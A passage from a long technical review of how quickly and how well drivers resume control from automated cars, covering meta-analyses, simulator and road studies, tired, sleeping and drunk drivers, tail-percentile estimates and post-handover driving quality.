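With two more seconds of warning at 120 km/h, drivers acted 0.79 seconds later, which left them 1.21 seconds more than before to deal with the hazard. At 72 km/h, they acted slightly sooner with the longer warning. A longer warning therefore still helps, even when it increases the average takeover time.

Experimenters generally recommended time budgets far longer than drivers took to act. Liang and colleagues calculated from their list of studies that drivers took over after 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average of 6 seconds before the recommended budget ended. Drivers need that remaining time to complete the manoeuvre.

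The takeover time T must not exceed the time budget τ, but T itself changes with τ, so engineers have to test drivers with the budget that the car will actually give them. A short average T is not evidence of safety, because people often respond fastest when they are in the most danger, and some of those fast responses are violent swerves or hard braking.

### What newer reviews add

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published up to 2025 and found no takeover time that researchers accept for all situations. They identified 23 factors that affect takeover time and divided them into the demands of the situation, such as road layout and traffic, and the capability of the driver, which includes fatigue, age and trust in the automation. Many of these factors vary together, and experimenters can change only a few at a time. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a time budget that adapts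 to the driver and the situation over a fixed one.

Researchers in Athens pooled 51 studies in a meta-regression, a method that relates the results of different studies to the conditions in each. They also found that longer time budgets go with longer takeover times, but the effect was small, at 1.8% for each extra second of time budget. Five more seconds would lengthen a 2.72-second takeover by only a quarter of a second.

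Findings conflict on how traffic affects takeover time. In the Athens analysis, it fell by about 11% with each step from free-flowing towards heavy traffic, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model it rises by 20% when the driver has to take other road users into account. Results from individual experiments also conflict. In one that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, and older drivers' times rose similarly. But in *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026), 51 drivers in a simulator took over significantly faster with 30 vehicles per kilometre than with 10.

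Heavy traffic may slow drivers' response because it gives them more to check before they change lanes, but it may also speed their response by keeping them more alert while the automation is driving. Which effect is stronger might depend on whether the driver has to change lanes or only brake. Dai and colleagues suggest that driving culture also matters, in which case engineers could not safely apply results from one country in another.

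Studies disagree just as much about the effect of road type. The Athens researchers found longer takeover times on motorways, while *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (2026) reports longer times in cities. In that simulator experiment, 18 drivers listened to music, watched videos or summarised news, and summarising news caused the longest delays. The sample is too small to establish which road type leads to longer takeover times, but the results suggest that a mentally demanding task delays drivers more than an entertaining one.

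The studies conflict even more sharply over urgency. The Athens researchers associate urgent requests with takeover times about 37% longer, while Zhang and colleagues' model predicts times 37% shorter in urgent situations than in relaxed ones. The two groups may mean different things by "urgent", since a request can sound urgent when the driver has plenty of time. These conflicts are a serious obstacle to designing a car that predicts its driver's takeover time. If the designers rely on the wrong study, the car may shorten the time budget when the driver needs longer.

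### Takeovers without a deadline

Most experimenters put an obstacle in the road, but many real handovers will be routine, such as when a car approaches its motorway exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines how long drivers take to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry.

A review of 25 studies found that drivers were given an average of 6.37 seconds to take over and took an average of 2.96 seconds. Among the commonly used time budgets, average takeover times rose with the time allowed: 1.14 seconds for a 3-second budget, 2.05 for 4 seconds, 2.69 for 6 seconds and 3.04 for 7 seconds.

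Researchers tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without another task to do. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The drivers generally took longer when they had been doing the other task.

These times show how long the automation may have to keep driving if it lets people take over at their own pace, but not how fast the same people would have responded to a stopped lorry. University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends that designers consider the whole range of times instead of only the average. A designer who copied a seven-second limit from an emergency experiment would hurry many drivers through a handover that the car could have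 announced a minute earlier.

Research on unhurried takeovers has remained fairly scarce. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a 2023 study of routine takeovers in real traffic, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues still described the field as focused mainly on urgent scenarios.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used a real car. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may feel less pressure to respond quickly. But they also know the experimenters are watching, and they probably expect something to happen. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size in seconds.

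One comparison suggests that drivers respond faster in real cars. Eriksson and colleagues repeated a version of the simulator experiment in a Tesla Model S with a different group of people. According to the survey by Favaro and colleagues, drivers with no other task typically took 3.08 seconds in the Tesla, about a third less than the 4.56 seconds in the simulator. Because the groups were different, the simulator may not account for all of that difference. The distributions of the times were strongly correlated, which supports the use of simulators for research.

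On a closed test track, drivers in another study from the same survey took 0.7 to 3.6 seconds, although some had been handling emails, setting up navigation or searching the internet. These times overlap heavily with the simulator results.

The largest set of figures from public roads comes from companies testing automated cars in California. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) found that test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control when the automation disengaged, with similar results across companies. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, three members of the simulator team, analysed field tests from 2014 to 2017, including 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, so most of the takeovers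 must have come from the quicker companies.

Most of the gap between 1.14 seconds on real roads and 2.72 seconds in simulators disappears when the drivers have similar jobs. California's rules required test drivers to monitor the road throughout and be ready to take over immediately, while many of the simulator participants were reading or holding a phone. For a Level 2 driver with no visual task who hears an urgent request on an empty road, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts about 1.5 seconds. The California figures are therefore better evidence about attentive supervisors than about the fallback user of a Level 3 car, who may lawfully be watching a film.

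The experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues comes closer to conditional automation, because the drivers could choose to do other things while the car drove. To take over, they had to press two buttons on the steering wheel. An earlier paper by Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2021) describes what appear to be the same drives as a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person drives while participants believe the automation is driving.

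All 30 drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds of every request. That is encouraging, but ten seconds is an upper limit for this group, not an average, and the drivers were responding by pressing two buttons, not by avoiding a hazard. Each request also came after only five or six minutes of automated driving. Drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already received. In traffic, looking at the road when a request comes may therefore matter more than a little practice.

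Some cars give their drivers less than a second of warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that in the 2025 tests of two real cars, the warning came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. In the fastest of Zhang and colleagues' 520 conditions, drivers took an average of 0.69 seconds to resume control, which is longer than either warning allowed.

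## How slow are the slowest drivers?

Suppose 99 of 100 drivers need 2.9 seconds to take over and one needs 12.9 seconds. The average is 3 seconds, the same as if every driver needed exactly 3. But with a time budget of ten seconds, the slow driver misses the deadline. A safety guarantee depends on how common such drivers are, which can't be determined from the average.

Zhang and colleagues warn in their meta-analysis that accidents may come from extreme takeover times, such as those beyond the 99.999th percentile, which only one takeover in 100,000 exceeds. They give the example of a driver asleep at the wheel. They say their results can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a crash or to set a safe time budget.

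Average takeover times give some information about the slowest drivers, because individual times tend to vary more in conditions where the average is longer. Zhang and colleagues could compare the average with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times spread around the average, for 397 of their 520 conditions. The correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Holding a phone therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by more than it delays the average driver.

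Takeover times are also right-skewed, meaning most are fairly short and a few are much longer. Nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no upper limit. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget based on the average may leave slower drivers too little time to avoid a hazard.

### From an average to a percentile

Liang and colleagues list the average and standard deviation for 28 experimental conditions. In one, from a 2018 experiment by Li, Blythe, Guo and Namdeo, young drivers were reading when the request came, in light traffic and with no urgency. They took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

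To estimate how many such drivers would be very slow, we have to assume a shape for the distribution. A common choice for right-skewed times is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. It has two parameters, which follow from the average m and the standard deviation s:

- σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²), which gives σ ≈ 0.469
- μ = ln(m) − σ²/2, which gives μ ≈ 1.174

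With these values, half of all takeovers last longer than 3.2 seconds, about 5% longer than 7 seconds, and about 0.8% longer than 10 seconds. The 99.999th percentile is about 24 seconds, more than six times the average. A car at 130 km/h covers over 860 metres in 24 seconds.

The last figure depends heavily on the assumed shape. The gamma distribution is another common choice for right-skewed times, and it can have exactly the same average and standard deviation:

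| Share of takeovers completed | Time needed, log-normal | Time needed, gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 s | 3.3 s |
| 95% | 7.0 s | 7.0 s |
| 99% | 9.6 s | 9.0 s |
| 99.9% | 13.8 s | 11.7 s |
| 99.99% | 18.5 s | 14.2 s |
| 99.999% | 23.9 s | 16.7 s |

The two curves agree up to the 95th percentile, which is about as far as you can check with an experiment on 20 people. At the 99.999th percentile they differ by seven seconds. Nobody has observed that part of the distribution, so an engineer who used either figure would be relying on an assumption.

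Some evidence supports the log-normal shape near the middle of the distribution, but it is little help in estimating how slow the slowest driver in 100,000 is. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. The ratio is 1.12 for the log-normal curve in this example and 1.09 for the gamma curve.

The 0.8% is also not the probability that these drivers would miss a ten-second deadline, because they were in no hurry and drivers generally act sooner when they have less time. If the figure did apply, it would be the first term in the bound on handover failures and would contribute eight per 1,000 handovers.

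A higher average doesn't always mean a longer tail. Older drivers in the same experiment took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If the times follow a log-normal curve, 1.2% of older drivers would take more than ten seconds, compared with 0.8% of young drivers. But the older drivers' 99.999th percentile would be about 23 seconds, slightly below that of the young drivers, because their times vary less relative to their average.

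### Who is missing from the averages?

The published averages leave out drivers who never respond. If 98 drivers take 3 seconds and the other two never respond, the published average is 3 seconds, even though 2% of the handovers failed.

Researchers could keep these drivers in the analysis. A driver who has not responded after seven seconds has a takeover time of more than seven seconds, which statisticians call a "censored" observation. Standard methods from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends, can combine censored observations with complete ones. Researchers can at least report how many drivers did not respond. Zhang and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the time of every takeover, so that others can study the whole distribution.

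Analysts sometimes remove slow cases later as well. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a machine-learning model on the 520 averages from the meta-analysis. They first removed the longest, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier because no other average exceeded 8.7 seconds. This was reasonable for a model of typical averages, especially because the drivers in that condition had seen a 60-second countdown. But if engineers cleaned data on individual drivers the same way, they would delete the cases that matter most for a guarantee.

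The participants who do respond are probably faster than drivers on ordinary trips, because they expect a request and have often just practised. This may shorten the slowest times more than the averages, since a driver who is waiting for a request is unlikely to sleep through it.

Few participants are exhausted, ill or drunk. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness or the length of the automated drive in their model, because many papers did not report them. A few researchers have studied these conditions directly.

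### Tired drivers and long drives

In 2016, researchers at the Technical University of Braunschweig tested 60 people aged 18 to 87 in a simulator. The German insurers' accident research group (UDV) published the results in *Tiredness and level 3* (2017). Half had slept less than five hours on average and drove in the evening, while the others had slept nearly eight hours and drove during the day. In each group, 15 people used automation and 15 drove manually. Nobody had a phone or anything else to do.

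Trained observers watched each driver's face for signs such as yawning and long blinks. Half of the sleep-deprived drivers with automation were moderately tired after about 20 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for those driving manually. Among rested drivers, half of those with automation were moderately tired after about 35 minutes, whereas those driving manually showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour. Some of the drivers with automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. Automation can therefore help to produce the slow drivers that it later has to call on. (Laboratory work on sustained attention, which a later section covers, helps to explain why.)

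The takeover request came when heavy rain began to interfere with the car's sensors. Within 6 to 7 seconds, 90% of the tired drivers had switched the automation off. But it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% of them to glance at both the mirror and the speedometer. The researchers treated these glances as signs that a driver understood the situation.

*Asleep at the automated wheel*, the journal version of the study, reports that sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds (standard deviation 2.1) to switch the automation off, compared with 2.4 seconds (standard deviation 0.9) for rested drivers. Only about 30% of the sleep-deprived drivers were slower, so the group's times varied much more than the average suggests.

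If takeover times in both groups followed log-normal curves, 0.09% of the rested drivers and 5.4% of the sleep-deprived ones would take longer than seven seconds. That is about a sixtyfold increase, while the average rose by a third. The exact ratio is unreliable because one or two people in a group of 15 can change the standard deviation a lot, but a modest difference in averages can still accompany a large difference in the share of late takeovers.

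UDV also found, reassuringly, that when the car in front braked sharply about five seconds after the request, tired drivers who had been using automation coped about as well as those who had been driving manually. It concluded that 12 to 15 seconds of warning is enough for most tired drivers. But a guarantee would have to cover nearly all of them, and the experiment did not include the kind of extreme tiredness that shift workers and lorry drivers may build up over several days.

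Long drives do not always slow people down. In *From partial and high automation to manual driving*, Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues (2018) found that the length of the drive did not affect takeovers. Their 64 participants drove a simulator with automation for one or two hours and readily used their own smartphones, which the study allowed.

The results may differ from Braunschweig's because the phones helped keep the drivers awake. UDV suggests doing this deliberately, with a task that the car controls and can presumably interrupt. It recommends that drivers with nothing to do use conditional automation for no more than 15 minutes at a time. However, a handheld phone adds about a second to the average takeover, so designers may have to accept a small delay in most takeovers to avoid a very long one in a few.

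### Waking a sleeping driver

Some fallback users will fall asleep, although they are not supposed to. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, mention reports of people napping in Teslas running Autopilot, which requires the driver to watch the road.

Tomzig and colleagues asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours and then come to a simulator in the evening. In three automated drives, the participants had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees, and in a fourth they stayed awake and listened to a podcast. The car then raised the seat, sounded a warning and gave 30 seconds' notice that the automation would switch off. Scalp electrodes recorded whether the participants were asleep.

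The drivers took 16.4 seconds on average to switch the automation off, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. This average includes 44 drives in which the person was already awake when the request came, so it doesn't show exactly how long sleeping drivers take. It is still well over ten seconds, even though the road was empty and straight and the drivers had practised a takeover before each session.

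After waking from the deeper stages of sleep, drivers had brain activity typical of drowsiness, but their hearts beat about 10 beats a minute faster than those of drivers who had already been awake. Tomzig and colleagues think the fast heartbeat may reflect the stress of having to act while still groggy. This grogginess, called "sleep inertia", can last up to half an hour.

Airlines limit pilots' naps to about 40 minutes to keep them out of deep sleep. In *Strategic naps in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) used the same 24 participants to test whether this rule would work in cars. Drivers took over more slowly after longer naps, but the number of driving errors depended on how deeply they had slept, not on how long. Takeovers were slower even after light sleep, so keeping naps short would not ensure a quick response.

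Pilots are also supposed to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty, which would be hard to allow for a driver waking up in a car on a motorway. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer resumed his duties less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. The incident report, cited by Tomzig and colleagues, identified sleep inertia as the main cause.

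How long a sleeping driver needs depends on what the driver has to be able to do:

- Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, woke 31 people and assessed their takeovers 15 seconds later. They made more errors than when alert, kept their lane very poorly for the first three minutes, and held their speed less steadily for at least ten.
- According to *Resync* (2021), which summarises earlier work by Wörle and colleagues, 60 seconds should be enough to take over after sleep, and sleep slows reactions by about three seconds.
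- Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025), in *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, put no time pressure on nine people over 33 drives. After a nap, they took 1.5 minutes on average to switch the automation off, and the longest takeover lasted about 3.5 minutes.
- heise's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*, on work at the same Fraunhofer institute, gives at least two minutes before a sleeper can act safely, compared with about ten seconds for someone resting with their eyes closed.

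Some people in the unhurried drives could surely have pressed a button sooner. But if a driver did need 3.5 minutes to take over, a car at 130 km/h would travel more than 7.5 kilometres in that time. A system that could drive safely that far after reaching its limit would have little need for a driver as an emergency backup.

### Drunk drivers

A driver who has been drinking may be especially tempted to let the car drive. In 2024, the Mineta Transportation Institute reviewed 53 articles on alcohol and driving and found only two on automated driving, one of which tested takeovers from conditional automation.

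In that experiment, 36 people with blood alcohol levels of 0, 0.05% or 0.08% faced seven kinds of takeover situation in a simulator. At 0.08%, drivers took longer to take over and controlled their speed and position less well. At 0.05%, the impairments were smaller and appeared in fewer measures. The experiment didn't test levels of 0.15% or higher, where a driver may not respond at all.

Drivers are also poor judges of their own condition. The Mineta Transportation Institute's review describes an experiment in which people underestimated how much alcohol was in their blood. A driver whose car asked "Are you fit to take over?" could therefore give a sincere but wrong answer.

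### When a longer time budget stops helping

The slowest drivers in a real population may belong to a different group from everyone else. Suppose that 999 drivers in 1,000 are awake and follow the log-normal curve for young drivers who are reading, while one is asleep and needs more than 30 seconds. The probability of a late takeover is then

P(T > τ) = 0.999 × P(T > τ, if awake) + 0.001 × P(T > τ, if asleep)

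With a time budget of 10 seconds, about nine takeovers in 1,000 are late, nearly all of them by drivers who are awake. With 24 seconds, almost every driver who is awake responds in time, but one takeover in 1,000 is still late. A few more seconds would prevent almost none of these late takeovers, because sleeping drivers need much longer.

The share of drivers who are asleep, ill or drunk therefore matters more for a strict guarantee than the exact curve of response times for healthy, awake drivers. That share is also much harder to measure in an experiment, because it depends on who uses the car, at what hour and after what kind of day.

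### How many takeovers would be enough?

Engineers could count failures instead of assuming a curve. If each takeover fails with probability p, the chance that n independent takeovers all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n do succeed, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

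| Independent takeovers, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 4,556 | 0.07%, or one in 1,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |
| 300 million | one in 100 million |

The third row uses the number of participants in all 129 studies of the meta-analysis. If each of them had taken over once without a failure, the result would still be compatible with one failure in 1,500 handovers. In fact, some participants in such experiments did not respond. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 66 times as many people, or 300,000 takeovers without a failure. A single failure would raise that requirement to about 474,000. The last row corresponds to the aviation standard for a car that hands over once every ten hours.

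The takeovers also have to be independent, and repeated takeovers by the same person are not. In the real-traffic experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues, 30 drivers all responded within ten seconds to each of four requests. Counting these as 120 separate takeovers gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the share of requests that drivers fail to respond to within ten seconds. But a driver who is slow once may well be slow again, so it is safer to count the 30 drivers. Up to about 10% of drivers could then still fail to respond within ten seconds to at least one of four such requests.

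Cars already on the road could supply data on many more handovers. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving itself for 300 hours a year and handing over once every ten hours, would produce 300,000 handovers a year. Some would involve tired drivers or happen late at night, conditions that experiments mostly leave out. The manufacturer would have to record every request, including those that ended with the car stopping by itself, and allow for the same drivers appearing many times. A new warning sound or a shorter time budget could change how drivers respond, which would make the earlier handovers weaker evidence about the new design.

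## How well do people drive just after taking over?

A short takeover time may come from an alert driver or a startled one. A driver who wrenches the wheel two seconds after the request has responded faster than one who takes four seconds to check the mirror and change lanes smoothly, but has probably driven worse. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a meta-regression of 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, more variable lane keeping and moderately more crashes. This doesn't show that quick responses cause crashes, since drivers respond quickly when they have little time, and having little time itself makes a crash more likely.

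### Measuring takeover quality

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, from steering angles to heart rate. Five of the main ones each leave something out:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting the obstacle, in seconds | Danger to cars behind or alongside |
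| Peak acceleration | The hardest braking or swerving | A gentle drift into an occupied lane |
| Lane deviation | How much the car wanders from side to side | A driver who has hardly begun to steer |
| Mirror checks | Whether and when the driver looked | Whether the driver understood what was there |
| Crash rate | The share of takeovers that end in a collision | Near misses, and blind moves into a lane that happened to be empty |

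Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A driver travelling at 25 metres a second, 50 metres from a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of two seconds. Researchers usually report the lowest value during the manoeuvre and treat a higher minimum as safer. But Liang and colleagues point out that drivers often achieve a high minimum by braking abruptly, which can unsettle them and endanger the car behind.

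Peak acceleration usually combines braking and steering, because both use the same limited tyre grip. The total is a = √(a₁² + a₂²), where a₁ is the acceleration along the road and a₂ the acceleration across it. A driver who brakes at 4 metres per second squared while swerving at 3 has a total of 5. On a dry road, tyres start to lose their grip at roughly 10.

Crash rate is the most direct measure of safety, but estimating it takes many drivers. If none of 15 drivers crashes, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, by the same 95% bound that applies to missed takeovers. Few simulator studies report crashes. Of the 36 simulator papers reviewed in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), all reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and only eight reported crashes.

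### Steering round a crash

How hard drivers brake or swerve after taking over means little unless it is compared with what people do when they have been driving all along. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) made this comparison in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. The participants worked on a visual search task, half on a handheld tablet and half on a display in the centre console. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request.

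After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed an accident blocking the lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the driver's own car would reach the accident. Another 17 employees drove the same route by hand and got no warning sound. The middle lane was free, so everyone could steer round the accident.

Gold and colleagues left out some drivers, for example because of motion sickness, and compared the rest:

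| Group | Drivers analysed | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 6.8 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 seconds | 5 | 2.9 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 5.7 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 seconds | 8 | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers who had used automation braked or swerved two to three times as hard as the manual drivers. In the automated group given five seconds to take over, the standard deviation was 3.3, so a driver one standard deviation above the average would have been at about the limit of the tyres' grip. Three drivers in that group stopped or swerved onto the hard shoulder even though the middle lane was free.

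Most of the drivers in both automated groups braked, which Gold and colleagues interpret as a sign that the drivers had too little time. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This had no consequences in the simulator, but on a busy road some of those who didn't look could have hit a car in their blind spot.

Average peak acceleration was 5.7 with two extra seconds and 6.8 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, that is weak evidence either way. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 160 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

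The manual drivers had been paying attention to the road, while the drivers taking over from automation had been doing the search task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from that of distraction. The combined effect is the relevant one for a Level 3 fallback user, since a Level 3 system lets the user do other tasks while it drives.

### Late or unprepared?

Drivers who take over late have less time to respond, which alone could make them brake and swerve harder. They may also drive badly because they have not yet understood the scene. An earlier takeover request would give drivers more time, but it may help less when a driver grabs the wheel before working out what is wrong.

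McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* and concluded that researchers had not separated the two explanations. They cite work by Happee and others suggesting that automation may worsen control simply because drivers start later. But drivers may also brake to gain time for a decision, or choose the wrong manoeuvre, such as moving into an occupied lane.

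The experiment by Gold and colleagues gives some evidence that lateness is not the whole explanation. The automated drivers with seven seconds acted after 2.89 seconds on average, which left them 4.11 seconds. The manual drivers with five seconds acted after 1.23 seconds, which left them 3.77. The automated drivers therefore had slightly more time left, yet they reached about twice the peak acceleration. But the manual average covers only four people, because it excludes one who changed lanes before the accident was visible. With that person included, the manual drivers had more time left.

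Soares and colleagues sorted 150 average takeover times from their 36 papers into four clusters, each with similar experimental conditions. Drivers in two of the clusters took almost the same time to take over, 2.54 and 2.64 seconds on average, but their crash rates were 15.4% and 1.7%. The cluster with more crashes had a longer average time budget, at 6.7 seconds compared with 5.8, and more of its experiments required drivers to do another task.

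These crash rates are based on only ten and eight averages, and some experiments used much harder situations than others, so the comparison can't establish why the drivers crashed. Still, nobody could have predicted the difference from the takeover times alone. In one experiment in the review, by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers whose gaze behaviour put them at high risk crashed in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for low-risk drivers. This suggests that what drivers had seen before the takeover request affected how well they coped after it.

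### What makes takeovers worse?

McDonald and colleagues found that drivers with less time to take over generally used the controls more harshly, came closer to the obstacle and crashed more often. Drivers also did worse in heavy traffic or bad weather, or when they had been doing another task, especially on a handheld device. Other findings conflict, including those on age. In one experiment, drivers aged 60 to 79 had fewer collisions than those aged 19 to 28, while in another the older drivers had more.

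Weaver and DeLucia (2020) got a weaker result for time budgets in a stricter meta-analysis of 51 experiments, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*. They found only "weak evidence" that shorter budgets impaired performance, and no effect from giving drivers extra information during the takeover. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that need the same resources as driving, such as reading, which occupies the eyes. Their analysis covered only Level 3, whereas Soares and colleagues probably included Level 2 as well, according to Shi and Bengler (2022).

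The weak result for time budgets may be partly due to the small differences that experimenters test. Many compare budgets only two to four seconds apart, with perhaps 15 or 20 people in each condition. They could easily miss a real benefit this way, as may have happened in the comparison between five and seven seconds.

Practice makes drivers better at taking over, as well as faster. McDonald and colleagues report that drivers crash and brake less often once they have experienced a takeover. In one experiment they describe, drivers made more steering corrections after a takeover than in ordinary manual driving, but the difference disappeared after ten repetitions. A driver whose car hands over a few times a year may never get that much practice, and an experiment that averages over many takeovers per person will overestimate how well such a driver performs.

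### Awareness and spare capacity

Some drivers may understand the scene and still have trouble dealing with it. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to measure situation awareness and spare capacity separately in an experiment in Delft. Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives and understands what is happening and anticipates what comes next. Spare capacity is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task, so it falls when traffic gets heavier or the driver becomes less capable.

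Each of 57 drivers took over nine times in a simulator, always with a time budget of seven seconds and a collision ahead on a two-lane motorway. The experimenters varied the traffic from 0 to 20 vehicles per kilometre and gave the drivers a memory task with three levels of difficulty. A blue box moved around a screen, and drivers pressed a button when it returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. Glasses with cameras tracked the drivers' eyes. After each takeover, the drivers answered questions about what they had understood and how demanding the takeover had been.

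The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover went. They started with facts about the driver, such as age and experience, and tested how much the predictions changed when they added awareness or spare capacity. Drivers with higher awareness responded faster, especially in their more reflexive actions. Spare capacity had more influence overall on takeover quality than awareness did, both in the drivers' own ratings and in the path the car took.

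This fits the idea that the speed and quality of a takeover have partly different causes. A camera that detects whether a driver is watching the road might therefore be better at predicting when the driver will act than how well. But the drivers rated their awareness and the difficulty of the task after taking over, and some may have rated the task as harder because they had just driven badly. Their reports of low spare capacity could therefore partly result from poor driving rather than explain it. The drivers also had only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving before each request, so they had little time to become bored or absorbed.

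### How long does driving take to settle?

Avoiding one obstacle takes a few seconds, but a driver may need longer to return to normal driving. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured this with 37 experienced drivers in a simulator in Leeds. The drivers used automation at 70 mph on a motorway with gentle curves. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. The driver then had to steer and control the speed for at least a minute.

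Merat and colleagues divided the first minute of manual driving into five-second intervals. For the first ten seconds, the cars hardly wandered in their lane, but the drivers also made very few steering corrections. Merat and colleagues conclude that the drivers had not yet properly resumed control. Between 10 and 15 seconds, both the wandering and the corrections rose sharply, and steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. A study that measured only the first ten seconds would have missed this change and could have mistaken the steady lane position for good driving.

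The drivers looked at the road fairly steadily after the regular handovers. When the automation had switched off because they looked away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. McDonald and colleagues liken this second kind of handover to a failure without a warning and link the 40 seconds only to it, but Merat and colleagues found that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in both drives.

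Unsettled steering is not necessarily dangerous. Over the whole period of manual driving after the first regular handover, the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane averaged 0.27 metres. A motorway lane leaves most cars at least 0.7 metres of room on each side. After the first handover triggered by looking away, the standard deviation averaged 0.51 metres, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also varied greatly between drivers, which suggests that a few wandered widely or changed lanes.

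The drivers in Leeds also faced no emergency during these handovers. They took 40 seconds to steer steadily again, but they might have been able to brake for a hazard much sooner. UDV's tired drivers, for example, coped about as well as manual drivers when the car in front braked five seconds after the request.

Other signs of recovery appear at different times. *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung*, a German study of handovers from automated to manual driving, reports that distracted drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to look at the side mirror and the speedometer, up to five seconds longer than manual drivers. About as many automated drives as manual ones ended in collisions or critical situations.

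### Protecting the driver in the meantime

The driver's abilities change during the settling period after a handover, so the set R of states from which the driver can recover has to be written as R(t), where t is the time since the driver took over. Two seconds after the handover, R(t) might include an empty, straight motorway but not a car cutting in. After 40 seconds, it might include both.

If the driver cannot yet be trusted to handle everything that may happen, something else has to protect the car for a settling period of S seconds. The proof horizon then grows from Δ + τ (the time between checks plus the time budget) to Δ + τ + S. A settling period of 40 seconds extends the horizon in the earlier example from 10.1 to 50.1 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 1.8 kilometres.

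Engineers could instead design the car to issue the request early enough for the driver to settle before reaching the hazard. A driver who takes over after four seconds and settles 40 seconds later needs 44 seconds of warning, or about 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h. That is feasible for a motorway exit on the map, but much harder for a broken-down lorry that the car's sensors have to detect. Drivers also tend to take over later when they have more warning. In the experiment with a 60-second countdown, they waited 19.8 seconds on average, so if settling takes 40 seconds, even the average driver would be ready only as the countdown ended.

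Another approach, which the German study suggests, is to keep driver assistance active after the driver switches off the automation. The assistance could brake for an obstacle or keep the car in its lane while the driver readjusts. This would probably prevent some crashes, but a proof would have to cover the driver and the assistance acting together, including cases where they steer in opposite directions. Automatic emergency braking by itself also falls well short of a guarantee, since it reduced crashes by 38% to 43% in studies cited by McDonald and colleagues.

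### Can a time budget be too long?

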